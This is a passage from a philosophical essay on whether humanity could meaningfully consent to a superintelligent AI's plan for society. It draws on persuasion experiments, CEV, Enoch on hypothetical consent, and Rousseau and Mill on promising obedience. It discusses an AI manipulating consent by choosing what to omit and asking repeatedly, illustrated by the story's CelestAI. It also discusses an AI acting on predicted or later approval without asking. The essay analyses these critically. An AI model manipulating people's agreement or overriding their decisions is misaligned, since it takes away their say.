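| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Asked people to sign a petition | 12.8 more people in every 100 signed in the first experiment, 19.7 in the second |
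| Velez and colleagues, 2026 | Argued openly about a basic income in one conversation | 21 more people in every 100 took the AI's side |
| Same | Argued covertly for eight weeks | About 1 more in every 100, which could be chance |

On a broader measure of opinion, the covert campaign did have a detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the single open conversation's. The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up its arguments, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw them. Those who used it also rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force people to discuss politics.

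Their conclusion is less reassuring for a vote on a utopia, because nearly everyone would want to discuss it, many of them with an AI. Suppose 45 per cent of people support the plan, and the AI has one conversation with everybody else. If it wins over 21 in every 100 of them, support rises to about 57 per cent. If only two-fifths of the people it won over are still persuaded a month later, support falls back to just under 50 per cent, so the result would depend on when the vote was held. This is only a rough illustration that combines figures from different experiments, but it suggests that a single vote would be a poor test of what people had settled on.

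We don't know how much more persuasive a superintelligence would be. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that every model tested changed views on immigration more than a video of a human advocate did. But the video lasted a minute at most, and a conversation has an advantage over any fixed message. There may also be a limit to how far anyone can persuade people.

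### A story about getting to yes

"Friendship Is Optimal", a 2012 online story by a writer called Iceman, is about an AI that is extremely good at getting people to consent. A games company builds the AI, CelestAI, to run a game based on the cartoon *My Little Pony*. Her one aim is to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies", in the words of TV Tropes, a wiki about fiction. She decides that the best way to do this is to upload people's minds into a simulated world, but she may do so only if they agree.

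CelestAI therefore tries to get them to agree. She can't tell the company's employees anything she believes is false, but she can choose what to leave out. She doesn't consider it coercion to put people in situations where their own choices make them more likely to accept. Readers on TV Tropes point out that she knows enough about psychology to arrange events so that almost anyone would say yes. As more people accept, civilisation falls apart around those who stay behind, which makes refusing less attractive.

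She also never stops asking, and TV Tropes notes that a yes counts even if someone says it in anger. Because a yes is final and she can ask again after every no, even a small chance of agreement adds up. If she asks once a week and the chance of a yes is always 1 per cent, the chance that a person has agreed after n weeks is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 41 per cent after a year and over 99 per cent after ten years.

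Governments have sometimes benefited from the same asymmetry. Irish voters rejected a European Union treaty in 2001 and another in 2008, then approved each in a second vote the following year. Before each second vote, the government obtained assurances on matters such as military neutrality, which gave voters some reason to reconsider. But it didn't hold a third vote on either treaty to check whether voters still approved.

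The agreements CelestAI obtains are suspect because she has arranged both the question and the circumstances in which people answer it. An AI that wanted to build a utopia and needed permission would have the same incentive as CelestAI. It could avoid lies and threats and still treat people's agreement as an obstacle to get past.

### Sour grapes

People can also come to want something without anybody persuading them. In his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, the social theorist Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox really has stopped wanting the grapes, because it is unpleasant to want what he can't have. Elster distinguishes such adaptive preferences from those of someone who deliberately trains herself to want less, or who has tried both alternatives and learned which she prefers.

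Someone who hears for ten years that AI will inevitably rule, and comes to like the idea, may like it only because it seems unavoidable. Elster suggests checking whether a person who wants something is free to do otherwise. If they are, necessity can't have produced the want. So people who still wanted to hand over control when they could easily go on governing themselves would not want it merely because they had no choice.

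The same suspicion can apply to people who say no. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll were against a world without work. Some of them surely find work valuable, while others may have come to accept it because they could never avoid it. But an AI shouldn't decide who belongs in which group, because it could then dismiss any refusal by saying that people had only adapted to what they couldn't change.

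### Safeguards

Hospitals already protect potential organ donors from pressure by people who want them to consent. In the United States, every living organ donor must have an advocate who is independent of the transplant team. Some hospitals will also give a reluctant donor a vague medical excuse, so that her family doesn't learn that she refused. A secret ballot would similarly keep refusals private in a vote on a utopia. A rule like the one requiring an independent advocate would bar the AI making the offer from advising people on whether to accept it. They could consult AIs built by other organisations instead.

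Auditors could also check what those advisers were telling people. Velez and colleagues suggest looking for changes in how a chatbot answers the same questions, since even covert persuasion has to appear in its words. *DeliberationBench* (2026) compares how people's opinions change after talking to an AI with how opinions changed in deliberative polls, where a random sample of the public reads balanced briefings and discusses an issue. If an AI moved opinions in quite a different direction, auditors would have reason to investigate, although the AI might simply have given better arguments.

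Requiring a yes in two votes a year apart would help prevent temporary persuasion from deciding the outcome. If a passing mood gave the plan a 30 per cent chance of winning each vote, and the moods were unrelated, it would have a 9 per cent chance of winning both. Letting a single no settle the matter for twenty years would help prevent the question from being asked repeatedly until people agreed. People could also approve the plan in stages, so that they could see how the new schools worked before voting on the courts.

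Pressure is harder to deal with. An AI could cure diseases however people voted, so that nobody had to accept a new constitution to save their child. It could also promise to protect people from more dangerous AIs even if they voted no. But to keep that promise, it might need much of the power they had voted not to give it.

No procedure seems able to remove people's dependence on the AI for facts that only it can work out. An auditor could catch a false statement, but not the omission of a consequence that only the AI could foresee. A second AI might catch the omission, but then people would have to trust the second AI. Even an honest AI would have to choose which consequences to mention, because a plan for a whole society has more of them than anyone could read about. That choice wouldn't matter if people would give the same answer to every fair description of the plan. But if the vote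 was close and the AI could predict how people would respond to each description, it would choose their answer by choosing what to tell them.

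## Is it enough that humanity would have agreed, or agrees afterwards?

An AI that could predict how everyone would vote might see no point in holding the vote. If it knew that 90 per cent of people would accept its utopia after a long and fair discussion, it could start building without one. Or it could build first and wait for people to approve afterwards. The neighbour who replanted the woman's garden could make the same excuses, saying that she would have agreed if he had caught her before she left, or that she obviously likes the roses now.

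### What people would want if they knew more

The best-known plan for acting on predicted wishes is coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, which Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for a superintelligent AI in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition" is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

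Under CEV, the AI would model each person's mind and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had spent longer growing up alongside everyone else. It would then look for wishes that these improved versions shared. In Yudkowsky's sketch, a strong and settled wish among 10 per cent of people could cancel out a weak and confused one among 60 per cent. The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Where people's wishes didn't converge, it would leave the matter open, and if nothing converged, it would shut down.

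The aim was to stop programmers from imposing their values on everyone else. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would give humanity emergency first aid and a few background rules, and that people would decide more by direct vote as they grew wiser. If the improved versions of people didn't want an AI to act on predicted wishes, the AI would replace itself with something they preferred, or stop.

Yudkowsky declared his essay on coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) obsolete before he published it, because it confused a way of finding out what society people want with a society for them to live in. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the idea, describes CEV as far too hard for anyone's first attempt at a superintelligent AI. It recommends starting with an AI that does limited tasks and keeping CEV as something people could agree in advance to try next. In a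 note added in 2023, Yudkowsky doubts that humans of ordinary intelligence should try it even after deliberating for a long time.

The same note accepts Thomas Cederborg's criticism of a method the philosopher Nick Bostrom had proposed for combining people's wishes. Under this method, everyone's representatives bargain over the future, and if they can't agree, a lottery makes one person dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people would create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to the other 99 per cent. Getting nothing would be slightly better for them, so the 1 per cent could demand the entire future in exchange for leaving them alone. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the rule for combining wishes, and someone would have to choose that rule before the AI could work out what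 anyone wanted.

Nobody has agreed to CEV, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim they have. He says that CEV would have no moral authority and that he wouldn't be obliged to change his mind if it disagreed with him. When a questioner objected that CEV would be an alien "gift" that fixed what humanity could not, Yudkowsky replied that the programmers and donors were human, so humanity would in an abstract sense be solving its own problems. But he also told the questioner to assign the moral responsibility to his institute and its donors, which suggests that they, not humanity, would have made the decision.

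The plan has one possible point at which someone would actually consent. Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and tell the AI only whether to proceed. Even then, only one of the six billion people then alive would have agreed. In Arbital's version, the people who contributed to the project could also reject the outcome, but the AI would predict their verdict too.

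People could actually agree to CEV as a procedure, even if they disagree about what is good. Arbital compares them to two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but agree on how to measure it. If humanity voted to run CEV, it would be making an open request with some instructions for working out what "good" means. There is little sign that humanity would vote for this, since most Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world run by superintelligent AI. CEV need not lead to such a world, but an AI that ran it today would be relying on a prediction that many people would drop their current objections.

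### A contract nobody made

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin explained in the 1970s why a prediction can't replace an agreement. He was criticising John Rawls, who had argued that just principles are the ones people would choose if they didn't know their position in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract isn't a contract, even a weak one. The fact that you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before you knew it was valuable, doesn't entitle anyone to make you sell it at that price on Wednesday.

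A defender of CEV could answer that the owner would have agreed only out of ignorance, while CEV asks what people would want if they knew more. But the problem remains even if the agreement would have been well informed. Suppose a widow would be happier in a smaller house, and would sell hers if she realised this. An estate agent who realises it first still can't sell the house without her agreement. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains that consent is a power, and that a power has its effect only when someone uses it.

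Hypothetical consent may also be redundant. Enoch asks why an unconscious patient would agree to a blood transfusion. Presumably she wants to live and cares about her family and her work. Those already look like good reasons to give her the blood. If she would consent for those reasons, and the doctor may treat her because she would consent, then the reasons themselves justify the treatment and her hypothetical consent adds nothing. Similarly, people might agree to an AI's utopia because it would cure their diseases and feed their children. An AI that appealed to their hypothetical consent would then only be telling us that its society was good, which we had already assumed.

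### Salt and blood

Enoch still thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. He explains this by distinguishing two values involved in autonomy. *Sovereignty* is having the final say over what is yours to decide, and *nonalienation* is living in line with your own deep commitments.

In his example of sovereignty, his daughter worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner. If he insists and she still refuses, she offends against his autonomy, because what he puts on his food is up to him. But none of his deep commitments involves salt, so her refusal doesn't alienate him from his life.

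To illustrate nonalienation, Enoch describes two patients who will die without a transfusion but refuse it. One is terrified of needles and may well wish he weren't. The other is a Christian Scientist whose faith forbids the treatment and is central to who she is. If both lose consciousness, Enoch thinks the doctors can treat the frightened man without much worry, but that treating the woman would still be an assault on her self. Her hypothetical refusal matters even though she can no longer decide anything. It isn't redundant either, because the doctors don't have to see any merit in Christian Science to have a reason to hold back. They would have the same reason if she were a Jehovah's Witness, because that commitment would also be her own.

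Hypothetical consent can therefore show that an action fits someone's commitments, but it can't give them the say. Enoch thinks having the say is extremely important in politics and matters most in sex, where nobody can turn a refusal into permission by describing what the other person would have said under better conditions. A dictatorship might govern in a way that suited everyone's deep commitments, and this would count in its favour, but it would be "still very much a dictatorship". He concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent are hopeless. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (2020), Enoch uses the same two values to explain why actual consent is so important and yet often suspect.

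Suppose an AI builds a society unasked, having correctly predicted that everyone would have accepted it. A devout woman wouldn't find herself in a society with no room for her faith, and a man who lived for his farm wouldn't lose it. The prediction would also be good evidence that the society suited the people in it. But none of them would have had any say in whether to live there. The AI would still lack their permission, and they wouldn't have authored the new laws. They also wouldn't have the duty to obey those laws that they might have had if they had agreed to them.

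The comparison with an unconscious patient also makes the AI's case look stronger than it is. Doctors guess what she would want because they can't ask her, and once she wakes up they have to ask. Humanity can already be asked, and an AI that could model eight billion minds could presumably also contact eight billion people. It might have to rely on a prediction in a real emergency, such as a virus that would kill millions within days, but changes to something like the tax system are rarely that urgent.

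Some people would say yes if someone asked them and object if nobody did. Enoch cites the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil's example of an absent colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent your borrowing it without asking. CEV could allow for such people, because if their improved versions wanted the real people to have a say, the AI would have to hold the vote.

But CEV might fail to secure even nonalienation. Enoch thinks there is reason to respect the Christian Scientist's commitments even if reason is entirely against them. CEV is based on what she would want if she knew more, and she might then no longer be a Christian Scientist.

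Yudkowsky saw this danger. He calls the difficulty of explaining a person's predicted wishes to them "distance", and he thinks an AI should be much more cautious about carrying out distant wishes than about treating them as warnings. If the distance is short, the AI could just explain and people would readily agree, but if it is long, the wishes may belong to someone they wouldn't recognise.

Fred's box is an easy case because he is only mistaken about where the diamond is. Enoch considers a composer who seems to have written a wrong note in her score. Someone who corrects it may be respecting her decision, since she presumably meant to write the right one. But if she insists that the note is correct, they can't claim to be respecting her decision by changing it. Yudkowsky accepts something similar between humans, and wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while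 Fred protested. He thinks different rules apply to an AI, partly because people predict one another so badly and are so tempted to interfere. A superintelligence might have neither fault, but it still couldn't claim to be respecting the composer's decision if it changed the note over her objection.

### Thanking it afterwards

Later approval is at least real. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin used it in his 1972 article "Paternalism" to explain why parents may restrict their children. He described this as a wager that the child will eventually see the wisdom of the restrictions. A girl who hated her swimming lessons may be grateful for them at twenty. In 1977 Rosemary Carter argued that later consent can also justify paternalism towards adults.

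Consent that works backwards is strange, though. If the later approval itself makes the AI's action permissible, nobody could know for twenty years whether the AI had wronged them. If a confident forecast of that approval is enough, the AI is relying on hypothetical consent again.

The law lets people adopt something that someone did in their name without authority. If the farmer's brother buys the racehorse for him without permission, the farmer can decide to keep it, and the law will generally treat the purchase as authorised from the start. But the farmer needs to know what he is adopting, and he could have refused the horse. People who have spent twenty years in a society they can't leave or undo are in a much weaker position.

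People can also welcome a result and still condemn how it came about. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas blinded a young man called Dax Cowart and burned about two-thirds of his body. He repeatedly asked his doctors to let him die, but they kept treating him. He later became a lawyer, married and said he was happy to be alive, but he still maintained that the doctors had been wrong to overrule him. Enoch imagines a Christian Scientist who is perfectly content after her transfusion, and he still thinks treating her was worse than treating the man who feared needles.

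Even sincere gladness about a decision may be weak evidence that it was right. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman discusses a teenager who has a baby. The teenager will love the child and be glad she had him, but this doesn't show that she was right not to wait, since she would also have loved a child she had at thirty. People in a society created by an AI would likewise have marriages, friends and children that they wouldn't give up for anything, but so would people in many other societies.

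The intervention may also produce the approval that is supposed to justify it. Walzer's Swedes could have made the Algerians grateful by drugging their water. We can refuse to count approval that comes from drugs or brainwashing, but ordinary upbringing is harder to judge. If an AI ran the schools, children could grow up thinking its society was normal without being lied to. Democracies also raise children to approve of democracy, so we can't ignore every opinion that a society has helped to form.

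People's approval of a society is weaker evidence that it is good if they would probably have approved of a bad one too. Suppose we initially think an AI's society is as likely to be bad as good, and that 90 per cent of good ones would win overwhelming approval within twenty years. If only 10 per cent of bad ones would do so, overwhelming approval makes it 90 per cent likely that the society is good. If 80 per cent of bad ones would, it makes it only about 53 per cent likely. An AI that was very good at winning people over would therefore make their approval less informative.

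### Does your life get better if you don't think so?

Ronald Dworkin later gave approval a more important role, arguing in his 1990 lectures "Foundations of Liberal Equality" that nothing can make a person's life better unless the person endorses it. Philosophers call this the endorsement constraint. On Dworkin's view, forcing a man to spend his days praying doesn't make his life better if he thinks prayer is pointless, even if prayer is in fact valuable. Dworkin was talking about what makes a life a success, not about comfort, so his view allows that a filling stops a toothache whatever the patient thinks about the good life.

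If Dworkin was right, an AI couldn't simply give people successful lives. It could give them health, free time and honest courts, but these would improve their lives, in his sense, only if they came to see them as improvements. Dworkin allowed that this could happen after some coercion. Children who have to practise the piano often come to value it, and they lose little if they don't. But he thought the endorsement had to be genuine, and that the coercion should be brief and limited enough to leave people with plenty of choices if they never endorsed it, which doesn't seem true of rebuilding the whole world.

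The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson rejected the constraint in a 2003 article, "Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint", and it does have some implausible results. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his unpublished manuscripts, which included *The Trial*. If Kafka thought they were worthless, the constraint implies that writing them did nothing to make his life a success. It seems more natural to think he was wrong about his own life. It may be closer to the truth to say that good things count for something whether or not you endorse them, and for more if you do, though Dworkin rejected this view. A life of prayer might be worth a little to a reluctant monk and a great deal to a willing one.

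If people can be wrong in Kafka's way, then some who hate an AI's utopia might be living better lives in it than they realise. This weakens the argument that imposing a good society on people who don't want it is pointless, but not the complaint that it wrongs them. The estate agent had no right to sell the widow's house, even if she might flourish in a smaller one.

### Growing into a constitution

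A people may be able to change its institutions as well as endorse them. In 1948 the United States, Britain and France told the leaders of the West German states to arrange for a constitution. German politicians wrote one and the Allies approved it, but the public never voted on it. Its writers called it the Basic Law because they thought it would be temporary. Thirty years later, the political scientist Dolf Sternberger coined the term "constitutional patriotism" for the loyalty it had attracted. Germans have amended it more than sixty times. Its last article allows the German people to replace it with a constitution of their own free choice, but when the country reunified in 1990, they extended it to the east instead.

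The Basic Law was never as foreign as Japan's constitution, which Americans drafted and Japan has never amended. India may be a better example. Much of its 1950 constitution came from a law that the British Parliament had passed in 1935 to govern India as a colony. The Indian assembly could have rejected these parts. By keeping them, it made them India's own without implying that the British had been entitled to rule.

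On Stilz's account, citizens could come to affirm an imposed society even if it never changed. Revising it would add the causal connection that Lovett and Zuehl require for authorship. After fifty years of amendments, an AI's society could belong to its inhabitants, much as a house comes to feel like its owners' work after they have knocked down walls and added rooms. But if people couldn't think of any amendment that would improve the AI's constitution, they might have the power to change it but hardly ever a good reason to do so.

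### Twenty years later

Suppose an AI builds its society without being asked, and twenty years later 95 per cent of people approve of it. If about 130 million babies are born each year and hardly anyone dies, the world's population will have grown from 8.3 billion to about 10.9 billion. The 5 per cent who do not approve would then be about 545 million people, more than the population of the European Union.

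People's later approval doesn't show that they would have agreed beforehand. Perhaps only 55 per cent would have accepted the plan after a fair discussion, and most of the others came to approve of it by living with the results. In that case the AI went ahead without even the hypothetical consent of nearly half of humanity. If 95 per cent would have agreed at the start, the AI has a better defence, because the society probably fits the deep commitments of most of those people, but it still denied them the decision. Among the other 5 per cent, those who merely find the new cities ugly are a little like the man who feared needles, while those whose religion can't survive there are like the Christian Scientist.

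The later approval also depends on what the pollster asked. Someone in Cowart's position would say he was glad to be alive but also that nobody should have overruled him. If the 95 per cent mean only that they like living there, they haven't excused the AI for not asking them first.

About 2.6 billion of these people, nearly a quarter, were born after the AI acted. It never took a decision away from them, so they have nothing to excuse. English law reached a similar result in 1866, when a court held that a hotel company could not adopt a purchase of wine its founders had made before the company existed, even though the hotel had used up the wine. The young can affirm the society as theirs from now on, but they can't consent on behalf of their parents. Even if all of them approve, about 93 per cent of the older people must approve too, so the AI hasn't simply waited for a more compliant generation.

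Even if the older people who approve also say that the AI was right not to ask, each of them can give up only their own complaint. Yudkowsky asks readers who fear the majority whether they are "sure you don't want a tyranny of the 95% majority". He has in mind infants and people with brain damage, who might lack the understanding to want help that nearly everyone else thinks they need. That is a good reason not to let every individual's wishes settle everything, but it doesn't apply to a healthy adult who has lived in the society for twenty years, understands it well and would still rather have been asked.

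The AI could now hold the vote it skipped, with another way of living as a real alternative. If 95 per cent voted to keep the society, they would have a say in its next twenty years, though they had none in the last twenty.

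## When does consent leave the objection standing?

Suppose an AI explains its plan honestly, pressures no one, and goes ahead only after 99 per cent of people have said yes in two votes a year apart. The other 1 per cent get good land of their own. Hardly anyone could then complain that the AI had wronged them. Yet many people would still be troubled by some of the things humanity could agree to in this way, such as obeying the AI forever.

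One possible reason is that people can make a decision without having any part in the decisions that follow it. A couple who marry go on deciding what sort of marriage they have, but when a man joins the French Foreign Legion, his officers decide nearly everything else for the next five years. Humanity might similarly be the author of its decision to accept a utopia but not of anything that happened there. If this is what troubles people, the objection should disappear whenever they keep the power to decide again.

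### Asking an AI to do as it sees fit

In his October 2026 essay "Against Against Handover", Scott Alexander suggests that people ask an AI to arrange the world. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that Alexander separates two views that critics often confuse. Successionists think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. Handoverists think people should keep putting their own interests first, but that putting AIs in control may serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible and describes five versions of it, called Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Teslo thinks Alexander prefers the last, in which people ask a godlike AI to arrange the world once they are satisfied that it is fully aligned, meaning roughly that it wants what they would want it to want.

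Teslo doubts that anyone could be sure of this. Even if they could, and nearly everyone voted for the request, the AI would decide almost all of the content, as with any open request. The request also doesn't say when the AI should stop arranging the world. If people asked it to arrange the world once and then leave it to them, they could change what they hadn't chosen. Under Alexander's wording, the AI can keep rearranging the world.

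Alexander argues that the state is a service provider, so people would lose nothing of value if it were automated. The argument has a lot of merit. Most people deal with the state when they want a passport, a pension or their rubbish collected. A woman who waits eight months for a hip operation takes no comfort in being, as a voter, a joint author of the policies that made her wait. People don't feel diminished by leaving the electricity grid to engineers, and a woman who hires an excellent accountant isn't less free because she no longer does her own tax return. Someone with one vote among five billion gives up very little by losing it. An AI could leave people the things they do shape, such as their friendships, their gardens and their children's upbringing, and give them far more time for them.

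The argument is convincing for issuing passports and collecting rubbish. But a state does more than provide services. It also settles disputes between its customers, such as who owns a piece of land, whom to punish and whether to allow abortion. Customers can also normally tell a firm what they want and go elsewhere if they don't get it, but people who made Alexander's request would give up both abilities.

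In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) denies that any single power could be trusted to settle such disputes. He sees every person and group as a coalition of wills competing for control, so there is no single will for an AI to carry out. He argues that any permanent peace creates "permanent losers who are right to reject their own disempowerment".

A near-unanimous vote answers only part of the objection. People who agree that an AI should settle their disputes haven't agreed on how it should settle them, so the losers may appear only later. Losers of an election can try again, but these defeats might be permanent. Some permanent defeats are welcome, such as that of American slave-owners in 1865. Zhou therefore needs a way to tell which disputes should stay open, and people will disagree about that too.

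Mowshowitz also opposes handover, but he points out that anyone who uses an AI to write software is already giving it some decisions. It therefore matters which decisions people give up and whether they can get them back. He quotes an OpenAI employee, posting as "roon", who thinks that organisations give AI more and more control whatever their original goals, because the ones that bet on it have done best. If that is right, people could keep the right to take a decision back but never be able to use it without falling behind.

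### Promising to obey

People who promise permanent obedience are openly giving up later decisions. In *The Social Contract*, Rousseau argued that a people cannot make such a promise. By the "sovereign", he meant the people when they act together to make law. The sovereign exists only because of the agreement that made them a people, so it can't promise to obey another sovereign without destroying itself.

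Rousseau also argued that a people can want what its ruler wants today, but that it would be absurd for it to commit now to wanting whatever he wants tomorrow. He concluded that a people that promises simply to obey stops being a people by making that promise.

Promises do bind people's future wills. A woman who borrows £5,000 has to repay it even if she no longer wants to. But she knows what she has promised, whereas someone who promises simply to obey doesn't. Monks and soldiers come closer to promising simple obedience, since they agree to follow orders nobody has yet given. But a Benedictine abbot has to follow the same written Rule as his monks, and a soldier may refuse an order to shoot prisoners.

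Rousseau allowed for rulers whom the people could remove. He thought a ruler's commands can count as the people's will as long as the people are free to oppose them and don't. He wanted regular assemblies to begin with two separate votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave it in the hands of the people now running it. On these terms, humanity could employ an AI as an administrator but couldn't let it make the laws, because Rousseau thought only the people could do that.

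Mill reached a similar conclusion about individuals. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that a contract to sell oneself into slavery should be void, even if the person knew what he was doing. Yet he let adults take very large risks with their own lives. If a man is about to cross a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, others may warn him and must then let him cross.

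Mill thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man sells himself into slavery. We leave a man's choices alone out of respect for his liberty, and by selling himself he gives up all later use of that liberty in a single act. The argument doesn't depend on how the master behaves, because a man gives up just as many decisions to a kind master as to a cruel one. It therefore applies to a benevolent AI as well as to a cruel one. Mill distinguished giving up freedom from accepting the limits on it that ordinary life constantly requires.

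The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg gave a strong reply in his 1986 book *Harm to Self*. "Autonomy" can mean the right to run your own life or the condition of actually running it. A novice who takes a vow of obedience uses the right in a way that reduces the condition. Stopping her to keep her self-directing would be paternalism, because it would override her right for her own good. Mill would let a man climb a mountain that will probably kill him, although death would also end his liberty. Feinberg still thought the law could reasonably refuse to enforce slavery contracts, partly because courts can't reliably tell whether someone entered one voluntarily. Nozick went further and said a free system would allow people to sell themselves into slavery.

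A superintelligent AI might be able to tell whether everyone really meant their promise of obedience. If it knew that they did, Feinberg's practical reason for refusing would disappear, and an AI that still refused might seem to be overruling humanity for humanity's own good. Zhou hopes that if powerful men try to hand the pen that writes humanity's story to a machine, the machine will "hand the pen right back". But if nearly everyone wanted the machine to keep the pen, handing it back would go against their wishes.

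In her work on paternalism, Shiffrin argues that judges who decline to enforce a grossly unfair contract need not be acting paternalistically, because they may simply not want to help one person exploit another. Likewise, a man who turns down a friend's offer to be his slave can say that he doesn't want to own anyone. An AI could refuse to be humanity's permanent master for a similar reason, without claiming to know better than people what is good for them.

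Feinberg and Mill disagree about whether a person may give up all their later decisions, but they agree that someone who does so no longer makes them. If Feinberg is right, a man can validly make himself a slave. He is then the author of his enslavement, but hardly of the forty years of work his master plans for him. Likewise, a people that validly promised to obey an AI couldn't complain that the AI had wronged it, but the AI would still be the author of the people's later laws.

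### Choosing a guardian

The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville worried about people who do get to choose again. In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), he imagined a mild, far-sighted government that looks after its citizens' pleasures, manages their main concerns and spares them the trouble of thinking. Unlike a parent, who tries to prepare children for adulthood, this government would keep its citizens as children. The citizens console themselves for having guardians with the thought that they chose these guardians. They stop being dependent briefly at each election, when they pick a master, and then become dependent again.

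These citizens keep the power to decide again, but they also need practice in using it, which they lack. Tocqueville accepted that electing the guardians was far better than leaving all power with someone who answered to nobody. But he thought people who had lost the habit of governing themselves would be bad at choosing others to do it. He even suspected that freedom was less necessary in great matters than in small ones, because people practise using their will in the small ones every day.

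Tocqueville's prediction looks too gloomy about the governments we have had so far. Denmark's welfare state is more generous than any he knew, and about 84 per cent of Danish voters turned out for the 2022 general election. But Danes run that state themselves by teaching in its schools, sitting on its councils and arguing about its budgets. A superintelligent AI could do all of that for them.

Airlines have a small version of this problem. In 2013 American regulators urged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because relying on the autopilot could weaken the skills that pilots need when it fails. An AI could similarly leave some governing to people, even where they did it worse. But this might not count for much if the AI stood ready to correct every serious mistake, since people might then enjoy governing without really doing it, like a girl who steers the car from her father's lap.

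Some founders of AI companies find elected or accepted guardians attractive. Parekh mentions a survey of whether they cite Iain M. Banks's Culture novels in interviews. In the novels, benevolent machines called Minds run a rich civilisation and people live well under their care. He adds that Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future. People in the Culture can vote on major questions, including whether to go to war, and a faction that opposes one war breaks away. They have more political freedom than Tocqueville's citizens, but readers still argue about whether they are more than well-kept pets. Since people in the Culture can vote and leave, critics who see them as pets must be objecting to some other loss.

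The Bible describes a people who insisted on having a king after being warned how he would treat them. In 1 Samuel 8, the prophet Samuel is old and his sons take bribes, so the elders of Israel ask him for a king. God tells Samuel to warn them and then do as they ask. Samuel says that a king will take their sons for his army, their daughters as cooks and bakers, their best fields, and a tenth of their grain and flocks. He warns that one day they will cry out because of the king they have chosen, and God will not answer. The people still want a king, so that they can be like other nations and have someone to lead them in battle.

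Hobbes quoted this warning in *Leviathan* as evidence that kings have absolute power, because the people heard the terms and accepted them. Thomas Paine reprinted most of the chapter in *Common Sense* (1776) as evidence that God disapproves of kings. Both could be right. The people's request, which included no way of going back, may have entitled the king to rule and may also have been a terrible one.

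The story also includes a benevolent ruler who lets people leave. God is already Israel's king, and he tells Samuel that the people are rejecting him, not Samuel. He tells them they are making a mistake, but gives them what they ask for. An AI that modelled itself on him would let people dismiss it in favour of someone worse.

Israel had a chance to reconsider about a century later, by the usual dating. When King Solomon died, the people asked his son Rehoboam to lighten the burdens his father had put on them. Rehoboam promised to make them heavier, and ten of the twelve tribes broke away. Hardly any of these people could have been alive when the elders asked Samuel for a king.

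### People who asked for nothing

In 1689 the English Parliament submitted "themselves, their heirs and posterities for ever" to William and Mary. A century later, Edmund Burke cited this promise against people who thought the English could choose their own rulers. Paine replied in *Rights of Man* (1791) that no parliament could give away people who weren't yet born, because one generation can no more own the next than one man can own another. Rousseau had argued similarly that even if a man could give away his own freedom, he couldn't give away his children's, because it belongs to them.

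Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison in September 1789 that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but must pass it on. To work out how long a generation's decisions should last, he used a French table of death rates to calculate that half of the people over twenty-one at any moment would be dead in eighteen years and eight months. He rounded this to nineteen years and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that time, and that enforcing one for longer would be an act of force.

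Jefferson's rule would give strange results in a society that had almost abolished death. Half of the people who voted for the AI's utopia might never die, so by his calculation their decision might never expire. Paine complained about people who tried to govern after their deaths, but these voters would still be alive. If 130 million babies were born each year, it would take about 64 years for people born after the vote to outnumber the 8.3 billion who were alive for it. Until then, the older generation could outvote them on everything.

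Madison replied to Jefferson in February 1790 with several objections. Each generation inherits improvements as well as debts, so it can fairly owe something in return. Property would lose its value as the date when every law might lapse came closer. And if people were bound only by what they had expressly accepted, a society would need the agreement of every new member as he came of age. Madison thought a society had to treat people who didn't object as having agreed. The political theorist Stephen Holmes later added that inherited rules can make people freer. A generation that inherits a settled way of holding elections can argue about schools and taxes without first having to argue about how to vote.

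People born into a utopia that earlier generations requested can't object merely because nobody asked them, since nobody born in Norway was asked about the Norwegian constitution either. Zhou began writing about AI because his daughter was about to be born and he didn't want her swept up in "a future of someone else's design". Every child grows up in a world that other people designed, but her objection would be much stronger if one designer had made all of it and she couldn't change any of it.

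Paine said an old law stays in force because the living could repeal it but haven't, and that this passes for consent. Jefferson had already rejected this argument. He wrote that the power of repeal would be as good as an expiry date only under a government where the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. No such government existed, he said, because people can't easily assemble, factions capture their councils, and bribery corrupts their representatives.

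A superintelligent AI might be able to provide the government that Jefferson thought impossible. It could let anyone propose a change, count the votes honestly and carry out the result the same week. People born into that society would not have asked for their inheritance, but they would have more power over it than any generation in history, provided the first generation had kept the AI answerable to later votes. Because they took no part in the first decision, they could become authors of their society only by taking part in later ones.

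### Tying your own hands

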